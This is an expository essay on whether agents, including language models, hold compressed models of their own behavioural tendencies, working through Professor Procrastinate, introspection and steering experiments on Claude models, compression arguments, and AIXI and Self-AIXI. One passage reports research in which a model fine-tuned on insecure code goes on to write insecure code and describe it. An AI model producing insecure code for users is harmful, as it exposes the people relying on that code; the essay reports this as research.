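# Agents that model their own behavioural tendencies: what such self-models are, whether they shape conduct, and how to test for them

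## Agents, dispositions and models of oneself

Some agents can describe how they tend to act. A person may know that he is short-tempered before breakfast, or that he always underestimates how long a repair will take, and use that knowledge when he plans a morning or promises a date. Here, a self-model is an agent's internal representation of its own ways of acting. Philosophers have argued about what a person should do with such knowledge. More recently, researchers have tried to find out whether language models have anything similar, how good it is, and whether it affects their behaviour.

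An agent is anything that takes in information about its situation and picks one of several actions. People, animals and chess programs are all agents. An agent's policy is the full rule that determines what it does in each situation it might meet. A person's habits and nervous system determine their policy, even if nobody has written it down. A disposition is a regularity in the policy, a tendency to act in a certain way across a range of situations. Dispositions concern what an agent would do as well as what it is doing, so a person can be short-tempered while asleep, just as an unbroken glass can be fragile.

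In *The Nature of Explanation*, the psychologist Kenneth Craik (1943) used "model" to mean any physical system that works in the same way as the process it imitates, in the respects that matter at the moment. His example was Kelvin's tide predictor, a set of pulleys on levers. It adds together oscillations of different frequencies to reproduce the rise and fall of the water at a given place, though it looks nothing like the sea. To use such a device, someone translates the situation into settings of the machine, lets it run, and translates the result back. Using a model is cheaper, faster and more convenient than working with the real thing, which is why the designers of the liner *Queen Mary* tested a small hull in a tank. Craik also warned that a model must break down somewhere, because it differs from the thing it imitates.

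Both points also apply to models of oneself. Consulting a self-model takes less effort than acting and seeing what happens, and the self-model will be wrong about something. A compressed self-model is one that is much shorter than the policy it describes and therefore gets some cases wrong.

Craik then suggested that an organism carries in its head a "small-scale model" of the outside world "and of its own possible actions", and tries out alternatives on the model before acting. A model of possible actions covers what an agent *could* do, but for some decisions the agent also needs to know what it *would* do.

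### The reviewer who does not finish

Suppose an editor invites a professor to review a book. He is the best person for the job and has the time. The best outcome is that he accepts and writes the review. If he declines, the editor will ask someone else, who will write a passable one. The worst outcome is that he accepts and never writes it. This is what would happen if he accepted, because he would keep putting it off even though nothing would stop him from writing.

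Philosophers call him Professor Procrastinate. Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter published the book-review version in 1986. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019) credits the original case to Holly Smith, in 1978, and presents a version about comments on a graduate student's paper. Proper comments from the professor would win the student a first-rate job offer, and mediocre ones from somebody else would win a second-rate offer. If the professor promised comments but didn't write them, the student would get no offer.

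The professor's policy covers every invitation he might receive, from any editor and in any mood. It includes a disposition not to finish the reviews he accepts. If he has noticed this, he may keep in mind a summary such as "when I accept a review, I don't write it". That summary is a compressed self-model. It is probably wrong in some cases (perhaps he does finish short reviews), but it is quick to consult. He can use it to make a self-prediction, an estimate of what he will do in a given situation, such as "if I accept this invitation, I will not write this review".

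A model of the reviewer's possible actions includes accepting and then writing the review, since he is able to do both. Only a model of his dispositions shows that he will not in fact do this. Philosophers disagree about what he ought to do. Actualists say he should decline, because he would not write the review if he accepted, while possibilists say he should accept, because he could accept and write it. The case stipulates that there is a fact about how he would behave and that this fact is known, but a real reviewer has to estimate it and may estimate badly.

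### Language models in brief

Much of the recent evidence about self-models comes from language models, because researchers can inspect and alter their internals in ways they could not with people. A language model is a large network of adjustable numbers, called weights, that takes in text and computes how likely each possible next word is. The system writes by choosing a word, adding it to the text and running the network again.

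Pretraining is the stage in which developers adjust a network's weights so that it gets better at predicting the next word in a body of text. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, this involves billions or trillions of examples and takes weeks or months. The result is a base model, which continues text and does little else. Given a question, it may well produce another question, as *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) points out, because questions often follow questions in ordinary text. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, more carefully chosen set of examples, such as conversations in which an assistant answers well. Post-training includes fine-tuning and the other adjustments developers make after pretraining.

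The prompt is the text that a user or developer gives to the trained model. It affects the output without changing the weights. Activations are the intermediate numbers that the network computes between the prompt and the next word, and they change with every input. Steering means adding a chosen pattern to the activations while the network runs, to push its output in some direction. An experimenter can therefore try to alter what a language model represents about itself by changing its weights, its prompt or its activations.

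### Four things people call self-knowledge

People and machines may have several kinds of self-knowledge, and it is easy to mistake evidence of one kind for evidence of another.

Some self-knowledge consists of plain facts about oneself. The professor knows his age and job title. A language model can output the true sentence "I am a large language model". But Lindsey (2026) notes in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* that a model may correctly call itself "a transformer-based language model" (the transformer is the usual design of these networks) only because its developers trained it to, not because it has inspected its own design. *Who Put the I in AI?* notes more generally that nobody compares such sentences with the model's internal states during post-training, because nobody has that kind of access to those states.

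An agent's self-conception is closely related to these facts. It consists of what the agent takes "I" to refer to and what it counts as its own survival. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) trained models on five self-conceptions, including one in which "I" refers to the weights and another in which it refers to the whole family of related models, including successors. A self-conception does not by itself determine how the agent behaves. For example, two professors might agree entirely about what makes someone the same person over time even though only one of them finishes his reviews.

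A machine can also have a model of its own body. In 2006, Josh Bongard, Victor Zykov and Hod Lipson built a robot that could form one. It had four legs, eight motorised joints, and sensors for tilt and for the angle of each joint, but its program started without any description of how the parts fitted together. The robot made a random movement and recorded the sensor readings. The program then produced 15 candidate models of how the limbs were joined and adjusted them to fit the readings. To distinguish between the candidates, it selected the movement for which their predictions differed most, and the robot carried it out. After 16 rounds, the program took the best candidate, worked out in simulation how such a body could move forward, and ran the result on the real legs. The robot moved forward, which random movements did not achieve, though it did not travel exactly as far as the simulation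 predicted. When the experimenters removed part of a leg, the program repeated the cycle, inferred the damage and produced a different gait.

The whole process used about 250,000 simulated trials and 16 physical movements, which illustrates Craik's argument that trying actions in a model is easier than trying them in the world. Bongard gave Scientific American the example of a damaged planetary rover, which might damage itself further or fall off a cliff if it made hundreds of thousands of real attempts. The robot's self-model clearly affected its movements, because the program computed the gait from the model. But the model described the robot's limbs, not any tendency to favour one gait over another.

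Introspection, by contrast, means finding out about one's own *present* inner states by a route that outsiders lack. Lindsey tested for it by steering. In one trial, he recorded the activations of Claude Opus 4.1, an Anthropic language model, on a prompt in capital letters and subtracted its activations on a control prompt. He then added the difference to the model's activations during a conversation about whether anyone had injected a "thought". The model's answer mentioned an unexpected pattern related to loudness or shouting before the added pattern had affected the text in a way that could have revealed it. At the best settings, this worked about 20% of the time in the most capable models he tried. Lindsey calls the ability "highly unreliable" and does not claim to have found the mechanism.

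On his account, a description counts as introspective only if it is accurate, depends on the state it describes by a path that does not run through the model's own earlier output, and comes from some internal registering of that state. He could test the last condition only indirectly. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) also requires an advantage over other people, called privileged access. It defines an AI system as introspecting when some process gives it information about its internal states more reliably than any process that uses the same resources and is open to an outsider with no special knowledge of the situation.

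The professor's knowledge about his reviews is a model of his own conduct across situations, most of which are not happening now and some of which never will, so it fits none of these descriptions. He may well have acquired it without looking inward, by counting the unwritten reviews or hearing about them from a colleague. A self-model of this sort therefore requires neither introspection nor privileged access, and someone else with the same records could build an equally good model of him. Introspection can also exist without such a self-model. A language model could detect an injected pattern every time and still be unable to predict whether it gives way when users press it.

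Language models sometimes produce correct statements about their own conduct. Betley and colleagues (2025), as summarised in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), fine-tuned a model on examples of insecure code. The model could afterwards output "The code I write is insecure", although nobody had trained it to describe its code. *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025) found that adding a single steering pattern to the activations could recover the full behavioural effect, though such patterns were specific to one domain of behaviour. This suggests something compact inside the network, but it falls well short of showing a general summary of how the model acts.

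All of these results rest on self-reports, meaning what an agent says about itself. A self-report may come from the agent's model of its own conduct, from a memorised fact, or from general knowledge about similar agents, and we can't tell which from the words alone.

### Functional selves, and three separate questions

A self-model needs dispositions to describe, and it is unclear how far language models have stable ones. A base model can continue a text in the style of almost any writer. *On the functional self of LLMs*, a research agenda posted online in 2025, observes that post-training gives the model a fairly consistent character and beliefs about itself. Without taking a position on consciousness, the agenda asks whether the model also has a "functional self", a lasting cluster of values, preferences, outlooks and behavioural tendencies that differs from both the assistant character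 that developers train and the roles that users can request.

The discussion around that agenda produced a working definition of the self as a collection of traits that is stable, meaning the traits show up across many contexts, and robust, meaning it is hard to push the system away from them. The self-model is a set of beliefs about those traits, and at least some of these beliefs can shape behaviour. Beliefs and traits therefore affect each other, at least during training.

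The author has since become less confident about the first half of this. In *Functional Self*, a February 2026 update, he still thinks that some of what language models do fits badly with the assistant character, but he doubts that this behaviour is coherent enough to be called a self. It could be a collection of shallow rules for particular situations, or other characters that appear occasionally. This doubt matters less for self-models, because even a bundle of shallow rules produces tendencies, and a representation of those tendencies can be right or wrong.

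The second half of the definition has a different problem. It counts beliefs about one's traits as a self-model only if they can shape behaviour, which settles by definition whether self-models can affect behaviour, one of the most interesting questions in the area. According to the agenda itself, language models' self-models might have no effect on behaviour, even during training, though its author would find that surprising. It seems better to define a self-model as a representation of the agent's own dispositions, and to leave open whether an agent has one, whether it is accurate, and whether it affects behaviour.

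Having a self-model has to mean more than having dispositions. *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?* (2026) defines the information a system contains as whatever an examiner could in principle recover from its internal states, whether or not the system uses it. The paper cites an experiment in which a simple classifier, reading a language model's activations, distinguished the model's correct answers from its incorrect ones with a score of 0.85, while the model's own assessments scored 0.74. The model therefore contained information that its assessments did not fully reflect. But recoverability is too weak a criterion for self-models, because a network's weights determine its whole policy, and an examiner with enough time could work out any disposition from them. A self-model has to be a part of the agent that represents the tendency, in addition to whatever produces it.

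Researchers still disagree about how accurate language models' self-models are. Binder and colleagues reported in 2025 that models predict their own behaviour better than other models do, even when the other models have trained on records of that behaviour. But Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, found that a model's predictions about itself did no better than its answers to the same questions about AI agents in general.

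An accurate self-model need not affect behaviour. The professor may know that he never finishes and still say yes to the next editor who writes to him. His self-model is then a readout, meaning that his own workings produce it but it does not influence his actions. Conversely, an inaccurate self-model can affect behaviour. A reviewer who has always delivered on time but has come to think of himself as a procrastinator may turn down books that he would have reviewed well.

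## Why a self-model has to be shorter than the agent it describes

The professor's summary of himself fits on one line, while a full account of his policy would have to cover every invitation an editor might send him. We can use information theory to measure how much accuracy he loses by using the shorter description.

### Length and error

A policy gives, for each situation s and action a, the probability π(a|s) that the agent takes that action. A self-model has two parts, both inside the agent. The first is a code m, which is a string of bits (answers to yes-or-no questions). The second is a decoding procedure, which takes the code and a situation and returns predicted probabilities π̂ₘ(a|s), called the agent's self-predictions.

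The length of the code is a number of bits. To measure its error, choose a distance d between the predicted and the actual probabilities, and average it over the situations the agent is likely to meet:

$$\text{error}(m)=\mathbb{E}_{s}\big[\,d\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s),\ \hat\pi_m(\cdot\mid s)\big)\big]$$

If in each situation the agent either does a thing or doesn't, d can be 0 for a right prediction and 1 for a wrong one. The error is then the share of situations in which the agent mispredicts its own behaviour.

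Lossy compression shrinks data, such as a photograph, by discarding detail. The number of bits used is called the rate, and the expected error is called the distortion. *Between Rate-Distortion Theory & Value Equivalence in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes the rate-distortion function as the minimum number of bits one must retain to keep the expected loss of fidelity within a chosen bound. Claude Shannon's original theory needs a known probability distribution over the things being compressed, and there is no obvious distribution over agents. The approach of de Rooij and Vitányi in *Approximating Rate-Distortion Graphs of Individual Data* suits a single agent better because it applies to individual objects, using the length of the shortest program that outputs each object. Nobody can compute that length in general, so they approximate it with standard compression software.

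A self-model's length has to include any part of the decoding procedure that applies only to the agent being described. Otherwise, someone could put the whole policy into the procedure, leave the code empty, and claim a perfect self-model of zero bits. The professor's understanding of what a deadline is adds nothing to the length, because he uses it for other things too.

### A thousand requests

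Suppose the professor does finish some of the reviews he accepts. A table recording whether he would finish each of 1,000 requested reviews takes 1,000 bits.

Now suppose he notices that he finishes if the deadline is under a week. Ten bits are enough to pick this rule from a list of 1,024, and we can assume that his general knowledge supplies such a list. The rule is wrong for 50 of the requests, or 5%.

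To recover the full table, he would also need the exceptions. Ten bits are enough to identify any one of the 1,000 requests, so a list of 50 exceptions takes 500 bits. A code that uses fewer bits for the common case and more for the rare one is shorter. The ideal code length is log₂(1/0.95), or about 0.074 bits, for each request where the rule holds, and log₂(1/0.05), or about 4.32 bits, for each one where it fails. For 950 requests that follow the rule and 50 that don't, the total is about 286 bits.

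| What he stores | Bits | Requests he gets wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The full table | 1,000 | 0 |
| The rule alone | 10 | 50 |
| The rule and its exceptions | about 296 | 0 |

Statisticians call a rule plus its exceptions a two-part code. *A tutorial introduction to the minimum description length principle* recommends the hypothesis that minimises the sum of its own length and the length of the data encoded with its help. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) applies the same sum to labels for known inputs. This matches the professor's case, because he already has the requests and needs to encode only his responses. By this standard he should include the rule, which takes ten bits to state and saves about 704. The two-part code still preserves every response, because it lists the exceptions. The professor has a compressed self-model when he drops them and keeps only the rule.

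With the rule alone, he is right about 950 requests. He also knows what his conduct depends on and can make a guess about request 1,001, which the table doesn't cover. But he no longer knows which 50 requests the rule gets wrong. This may not matter much if they are scattered at random, but if they all come from one editor, he will mislead that editor every time, and a second short rule would be worth adding. The 5% error rate also counts all requests equally. A measure that gave more weight to a review on which somebody's job depended might rate the same rule much lower. The error rate also has to be compared with the base rate. If he finished just 50 reviews in 1,000, "I never finish" would be wrong only 5% of the time too.

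A short rule predicts the professor's responses well only because they are regular. If coin tosses had decided all 1,000 of them, a code that got 95% right would need about 714 bits. Almost no possible policy has a good ten-bit summary. Ten bits can distinguish only 1,024 rules, and each rule gets at least 950 responses right in fewer than 2²⁸⁷ of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible tables of responses, so all the rules together cover fewer than 2²⁹⁷ tables.

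### The diagonal argument

An agent with plenty of memory might store the rule and every exception to it. Even this would fail for some agents, because they can read their own predictions.

1. The self-model gives a definite prediction for every situation, before the agent acts.
2. The agent can look up that prediction.
3. In at least one situation, the agent's policy is to look up the prediction and do the opposite.

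Any prediction the self-model makes in that situation is false. A self-model that meets the first two conditions therefore cannot be accurate in every situation if its agent meets the third.

The physicist Seth Lloyd gives a more general version of this argument in *A Turing test for free will* (2013), concluding that it is "less efficient to simulate yourself than it is simply to be yourself". He treats deciders as computer programs that answer yes or no, and gives each a number, so that one program's number can serve as another's input. Let f(d, k) be the answer that decider d gives to problem k within a time limit T, with silence counting as no. Suppose some method could work out every f(d, k) within T. Then you could build a decider g that takes a problem k, works out f(k, k) and answers the opposite, also within T. Given its own number as the problem, g must answer f(g, g), because the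 method is right about every decider, but it must also answer the opposite, because it was built to. This is a contradiction, so no such method exists. Any general method for predicting deciders must sometimes take longer than the decider does.

The theorem rules out a method that is fast and right about every decider on every problem, which leaves a lot of room for approximate self-models. Lloyd notes that algorithms can be improved to fail less and less often, and that a decider may answer "I don't know", which amounts to giving up the first premise. He also reports that for years he would study the menu of a restaurant in Santa Fe at length and then order the same half plate of chile rellenos, as his wife always knew he would. She presumably predicted this without simulating his deliberations, and nothing in the theorem prevented Lloyd from using the same very short model of himself.

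The second premise can fail too. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of the problems facing agents that are part of the world they reason about, considers someone who does the opposite of whatever a predictor tells them. The predictor can be right about this person only if it doesn't tell them its prediction. Similarly, a self-model that is only a readout can be right about a contrary agent, because the agent never consults it.

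A stronger claim would cause more trouble. In *Computational irreducibility and compatibilism*, Krumm and Müller (2021) conjecture that reproducing what a process does typically requires an almost exact step-by-step copy of it, however long the prediction takes. They illustrate this with an emotional cook who chooses each morning among thousands of breakfasts. They could not settle the conjecture. Even if it is true, it concerns predictors that reproduce every machine's output exactly, not someone who guesses that the cook will probably make an omelette.

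### The size argument

An agent that modelled the world in every detail would have to model itself in every detail. As *Embedded Agency* points out, its self-model would then have to be as big as the whole agent. Time is an obstacle as well as storage. A program can contain or read its own source code, and a network that could read its own weights would have a complete description of itself without using any more memory, but it would still need time to work out what those weights do in a given situation.

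A commenter on the online post *World-models containing self-models* makes a version of the argument based on computation steps instead of bits of memory.

1. The agent makes its predictions by running every hypothesis of up to l bits for up to t steps each.
2. There are about 2ˡ such hypotheses, so the agent needs about t × 2ˡ steps.
3. To simulate the agent, a hypothesis would have to go through all of those steps.
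4. Each hypothesis gets only t steps.

So none of the agent's hypotheses can simulate the agent. *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* gives the total in the second premise as the running time of a design that runs every program within set limits and picks the best output. With l at 20 and t at 1,000, the agent takes about a billion steps, while each hypothesis is limited to a thousand. Raising t doesn't help, because the agent's total grows in proportion.

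The argument is sound for agents built this way, which closely resemble the idealised agents that theorists use to study self-prediction, but people and language models don't work through every hypothesis. The argument also applies only to self-prediction by simulation. The professor's rule predicts what he will do from the deadline, without simulating his reasoning, and takes almost no time. Earlier in the same discussion, the post's author had proposed that the agent learn a model of the world that contains a model of itself, "approximate or precise", and the professor's rule is an approximate one. The commenter still worried that nobody had a good theory of how a small computation should reason about the outcome of a much larger one, and the author accepted this as a real problem. That seems right, but an agent can use a rule of thumb about itself before anyone has a theory of why such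 rules work.

The post also describes a case where a crude self-model would be enough. A learning system can take an action that brings a fairly large reward but then forces it to do nothing for the rest of the episode. Its model covers the results of each action, so it learns what doing nothing leads to, but it never learns that taking the rewarded action will leave it doing nothing. It therefore keeps planning as if it could choose freely afterwards. A professor makes the same mistake when he accepts a review because he could write it, without considering whether he would. The proposed fix is a second model that predicts the next state from the current state alone, and so has to learn what the system tends to do.

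### A symbol for oneself

These arguments limit what a self-model can be, but they don't explain why an agent would form one. Schmidhuber (2008), in *Driven by Compression Progress*, proposes that self-models arise from compression. He imagines an agent that stores its whole history of actions and observations and keeps looking for shorter ways to encode it. Such an agent will form internal symbols for things that recur. The sun comes up every day, for example, so a reusable code for daylight takes less space than each morning's raw data. The agent itself is involved in every action and observation, so Schmidhuber infers that it would gain from an internal symbol for itself, perhaps a pattern of neural activity. He adds that we could call the agent self-aware or conscious whenever that symbol is active, but the compression argument doesn't depend on this much larger claim.

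The inference is a little too quick, because something present in every entry of a record doesn't need a symbol to mark its presence. Diarists often leave out the word "I" for this reason. Regularities in the agent's behaviour do save bits, as the professor's rule shows. Each request in his history takes one bit to record in a table. The rule takes ten bits to state but reduces each request to about 0.286 bits, so it saves bits overall from the fifteenth request onwards. A symbol for oneself would be useful for giving many such rules the same subject, such as the one about deadlines and the one about repairs. Schmidhuber's argument is theoretical. It gives a reason to expect compressed self-models in agents that compress their histories, but it doesn't show that any particular agent has one.

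His agent could also shorten its records by behaving more regularly, because its own actions are part of the history and regular actions are easier to describe.

### Networks that became easier to predict

In *Unexpected Benefits of Self-Modeling in Neural Systems*, Premakumar, Vaiana and colleagues (2024) found something similar in small neural networks. They trained networks to classify images or texts and also to predict the activations of some of their own inner layers. Training minimised a weighted sum of the classification error and the self-prediction error. Because the predictions and the activations both depended on the network's weights, training could reduce the self-prediction error by improving the predictions or by making the activations more predictable.

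The researchers used three tasks and trained each version of each network ten times. For handwritten digits, they used simple networks with a hidden layer of 64, 128, 256 or 512 units, and gave self-prediction a weight of 1, 5, 10, 20 or 50 in the sum. For small colour photographs in ten categories, they used a larger standard design, ResNet18, with weights of 0.5, 1 and 2. The third task was to tell whether a film review was favourable, with weights of 100 and 500.

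They measured complexity in two ways. One was the spread of the weights in the network's final layer, since the network can practically ignore an input whose weight is near zero. The other was the real log canonical threshold, which they estimated by sampling around the trained weights and interpret as the number of dimensions the trained network effectively uses. Before measuring, they removed the self-prediction outputs so that the networks they compared had identical structure.

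Self-predicting networks were simpler in all three tasks, with a lower effective dimension and a narrower spread of weights. The effective dimension fell further as self-prediction got more weight. The spread followed the same pattern for the film reviews and mostly for the digits, but not for the photographs. Accuracy hardly changed, apart from a small improvement on the film reviews. The exceptions were the two smallest digit networks at the two highest self-prediction weights, which often failed to learn the digits and gave meaningless readings of effective dimension.

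Premakumar and colleagues conclude that part of learning to model oneself is learning to be easy to model. A reader of their post about the work, *Self-prediction acts as an emergent regularizer*, suggested a simpler explanation. A network could always predict that its activations are zero, and training could then shrink the activations until the prediction was nearly right. This would indirectly penalise large activations, a familiar technique for simplifying networks, without any real self-modelling. The researchers answered that their training signal depends on how the activations vary together and doesn't simply push them towards zero. They agreed that a comparison with an ordinary activation penalty was a good idea, but had not yet run it. Without that comparison, the experiment shows that training a network to predict itself can change the network, but not that self-modelling causes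 the change.

These networks also lacked compressed self-models in the sense used here. In the digit networks, the outputs that predicted the hidden layer read directly from that layer, one output for each unit, so a plain copy would have been a perfect prediction. Training reportedly moved towards copying but stopped short of it. The networks also predicted their present activations rather than how they would act across many situations. The networks in *Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?* (2026) come somewhat closer to the second kind of prediction, because they learn to predict how an intervention on their own structure would affect their functioning. The change that self-modelling makes in a network may also be visible from outside. In *Testing Components of the Attention Schema Theory in Artificial Neural Networks*, Farrell, Ziman and Graziano (2024) found that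 when a network learned to model its own attention, other networks could classify its attention more easily.

### A thermostat, a habit and a generalisation

A thermostat set to 20 degrees contains a very short code, its set point, from which anyone who knows how thermostats work can predict everything it does. The set point isn't a self-model, because it produces the behaviour and the device has no procedure for turning it into a prediction. Lloyd makes a similar point when he says that a thermostat is too simple to do anything but behave. The set point also can't misdescribe the thermostat, since turning the dial to 15 makes it start heating at 15. But if the thermostat had a small screen that showed "heats below 20", taken from a separately stored number, the screen would be wrong if somebody turned the dial without updating that number. The stored number would be a self-model, though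 a trivial one and only a readout.

Habits are a harder case because they really are compressed. Suppose the professor says yes to one particular editor without thinking about it. He has replaced a lot of deliberation with a short rule, but this shortens his policy, not a model of himself. *An information-theoretic account of semantic interference in word production* (2020) measures the complexity of a policy by how much the situation reveals about the action, and treats this as the number of bits an agent must store to remember the policy. According to *On Rate-Distortion Theory in Capacity-Limited Cognition & Reinforcement Learning* (2022), agents under a very tight limit of this sort act more randomly, and approach the best policy as the limit loosens. None of this requires the agent to represent what it tends to do. The professor's habit may be unwise, but only his belief that he always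 says yes to her can be false.

A belief about "agents like me" can be false. Suppose the professor has never looked at his own record but believes that academics finish reviews only when the deadline is close. Combined with the fact that he is an academic, this belief predicts how he will handle every request, perhaps as well as his own ten-bit rule does. It seems best to count the belief as a self-model once he applies it to himself, since it then meets the definition. But it contains nothing specific to him and would stay the same if he reformed, so its accuracy about him depends on how typical he is. The same problem arises when a language model's description of itself would fit any AI system. A test of what an agent knows about itself in particular has to measure how much better its self-predictions are than those it could make from the generalisation alone. If every academic follows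 the deadline rule, the professor's own records will not improve his predictions.

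## Choosing in the light of one's own predicted conduct

An agent that understands the world well can still choose badly if it is wrong about what it will do next. In a simple case from *World-models containing self-models*, a learning system takes a tempting reward and then has to sit idle. Suppose an episode lasts ten steps and each step of ordinary work earns 1 point. At the first step only, the system can instead press a button that earns 4 points but forces it to do nothing for the other nine steps.

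The system plans by building a tree of possible futures. It simulates each action from the current state, using its learned model to predict the next state and reward, and repeats this from each predicted state. It then takes the first action of the branch with the highest total reward. Because its model never learns that the button leads to idleness, the tree contains branches in which the system presses the button and then works. The predicted total for pressing the button is therefore 4 + 9 = 13 points, compared with 10 for working throughout, so the system presses it, then idles and gets only 4.

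The proposed fix was a second model that predicts the next state without being told the action. To value pressing the button, the system uses its original model for the first step and this action-free model for the remaining nine. It now values pressing the button at 4 points and, provided it has usually kept working after passing up the button, values working at 10.

A commenter objected that this ignores the agent instead of modelling it. The action-free model mixes the system's habits with the workings of the world. If a programmer rewrote the system, the model would keep predicting the old habits until it had enough data on the new ones. A model that could reason about the agent's source code could predict the new habits without first observing them.

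### The reviewer's odds

Professor Procrastinate faces a similar choice when an editor asks him for a review. Suppose accepting and finishing the review is worth +10, accepting and failing to finish is worth −5, and declining is worth 0. If p is the chance that he would finish after accepting, then accepting is worth 10p − 5(1 − p) = 15p − 5 on average, so he should accept only if p is more than one third.

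He can get p from his ten-bit self-model, the rule that he finishes when the deadline is under a week. If half of the earlier thousand requests had short deadlines, and the 50 exceptions to the rule were split evenly between the two halves, he would finish 475 of the 500 reviews with short deadlines and 25 of the other 500.

| Which requests he accepts | Finished | Unfinished | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
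| All of them | 500 | 500 | 2,500 |
| Those with a deadline under a week | 475 | 25 | 4,625 |
| Exactly those he would finish | 500 | 0 | 5,000 |

The rule is worth 2,125 points to him, and the other 990 bits of the full table would add only 375. A crude rule works because he only needs to know whether his chance of finishing, p, is above one third. He loses nothing if he estimates 60% when the truth is 95%, but if he estimates 40% when the truth is 25%, he accepts a review that is worth −1.25 points on average. The calculation assumes that p stays the same whatever he predicts, which may be false if the prediction affects whether he finishes.

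### Actualists and possibilists

The one-third rule takes the professor's later failure as given, as actualists recommend. A possibilist values accepting by the best the professor could do afterwards, which is 10 points, and so tells him to accept however small p is. The possibilist ignores only failures the professor could avoid, and can still count the chance that he will break his wrist and be unable to write. The two views therefore disagree only about agents who could do better later but won't. They agree about the button, because the system *cannot* work after pressing it.

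The main objection to possibilism is that following it can predictably lead to the worst outcome. If p is 10%, accepting is 3.5 points worse on average than declining, and the editor loses the passable review somebody else would have written. Jackson and Pargetter made this objection in 1986 and concluded that the professor ought to decline. They also held that he ought to accept *and write*. To maintain both claims, they denied that a duty to do two things together implies a duty to do each.

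Possibilists can answer that accepting is part of the right course and that the professor's fault lies in not writing. They also object that actualism is too lenient. A diligent colleague would have to accept, while the professor is excused only because he is unreliable. Worse, if a thief would steal a fortune unless he stole a small sum first, actualism seems to imply that he should steal the small sum. Jackson and Pargetter can reply that the professor is still open to criticism because he fails in his duty to accept and write, but many people will still find this too lenient.

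Much of this dispute is about how to judge the professor. A possibilist can consistently say that, *given* that he won't write the review, he should decline, and an agent deciding what to do next needs this sort of conditional advice. But the advice depends on an accurate prediction, and a reliable reviewer who wrongly expects to procrastinate will turn down work he would have done well.

### AIXI leaves itself out

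Theorists have studied the same choice in ideal agents with unlimited computing power, and they can prove theorems about such agents. The best known is AIXI, which Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000 as a standard of ideal behaviour for an agent that starts with no knowledge of its world.

At each step, AIXI takes an action a and receives a percept e, which consists of an observation and a reward. Its hypotheses are all the computable environments, that is, all the programs that could be turning its actions into percepts. Each environment ν has a weight w(ν), which is larger for shorter programs. AIXI raises the weights of environments that predicted its percepts well and lowers the others, following Bayes' rule. If h is the history of actions and percepts so far, the weighted mixture ξ predicts the next percept:

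$$\xi(e\mid h,a)=\sum_{\nu} w(\nu\mid h)\,\nu(e\mid h,a)$$

AIXI then searches all possible futures and takes the action with the highest expected reward, giving less weight to later rewards and assuming that it will choose optimally at every later step. No real computer could carry out this search.

AIXI's mixture takes actions as inputs and doesn't predict them. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) compares AIXI to a video game player who watches the screen and presses buttons but doesn't think the game is simulating him. AIXI also couldn't simply add itself to its list of hypotheses, because the list contains only computable programs and AIXI is not computable. This difficulty is related to the size argument in the last section.

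*Unbounded Embedded Agency* (Wyeth, 2025) illustrates the harm this can do with an example credited to Samuel Alexander. A robot is cleaning up a nuclear disaster site, and in some rooms the radiation flips bits in its hardware and makes it misbehave. If AIXI controlled the robot, it would keep going back into those rooms, each time planning to behave properly inside. AIXI is more optimistic about itself than any possibilist, because it expects to act well even in situations where it is unable to.

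### Self-AIXI

*Self-Predictive Universal AI* (Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues, 2023) defines a version of AIXI that predicts its own actions in order to save computation. AIXI has to repeat its enormous search after every percept, whereas an agent that learns to predict its own choices can reuse the computation behind them. Game-playing programs such as MuZero already do something similar when they train a network to predict the moves a search would select.

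Self-AIXI keeps AIXI's mixture of environments and adds a mixture of policies. Let P be a set of candidate policies, and let ω(π|h) be the weight that the agent gives to the hypothesis that its own policy is π. Its prediction of its next action is the weighted average

$$\zeta(a\mid h)=\sum_{\pi\in P}\omega(\pi\mid h)\,\pi(a\mid h)$$

After the agent takes action a and receives percept e, it multiplies each policy's weight by the probability which that policy gave to the action, relative to the average:

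$$\omega(\pi\mid hae)=\omega(\pi\mid h)\,\frac{\pi(a\mid h)}{\zeta(a\mid h)}$$

Now let Q^π_ν(h,a) be the expected discounted reward from taking action a and then following policy π in environment ν. Self-AIXI averages this over both mixtures and takes the action with the highest result:

$$\pi_S(h)=\arg\max_a\ \sum_{\pi\in P}\omega(\pi\mid h)\sum_{\nu}w(\nu\mid h)\,Q^{\pi}_{\nu}(h,a)$$

It optimises only the next action. For everything after that, it uses its prediction of what it will do.

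Suppose the professor applies this method to invitations. He gives equal weight to two policies he might have, a diligent one that finishes 90% of accepted reviews and a lazy one that finishes 10%. His predicted chance of finishing is 50%, so accepting is worth 2.5 and he accepts. He then doesn't finish the review, so the weight of the diligent policy falls from 0.5 to 0.1 and that of the lazy one rises to 0.9. His predicted chance is now 0.1 × 90% + 0.9 × 10% = 18%, so accepting the next invitation is worth −2.3 and he declines.

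Catt and colleagues prove that Self-AIXI comes to do as well as AIXI, in the following sense. Let V\* be the highest value that any policy could achieve from a given history, judged by the mixture ξ, and let V^S be the value of Self-AIXI's own policy judged in the same way. For every true environment μ among the hypotheses,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\mu}\big[V^{*}(h_t)-V^{S}(h_t)\big]\to 0\quad\text{as } t\to\infty$$

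where h_t is the history after t steps and the expectation is over histories that Self-AIXI itself generates. The idea is that the self-model eventually learns to predict the agent's choices, including the small improvement that each choice makes on what the self-model had predicted. Once it does, no single change of action would bring a noticeable gain, and under the right conditions this means that the whole policy is nearly optimal.

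The proof assumes that the true environment is among those considered, that Self-AIXI's own policy is in P, and that this policy is "sensible off-policy". The last condition limits the policy's expected shortfall, which is the gap between the best achievable value and the policy's own value. Compared with the action the agent actually takes next, no other action may raise the expected shortfall by a factor of 1/γ or more, where γ is the factor by which the agent discounts each later step. If γ is 0.9, another action can raise it by at most about 11%. Catt and colleagues conjecture that Self-AIXI meets this condition outside some exotic cases, but they haven't proved it.

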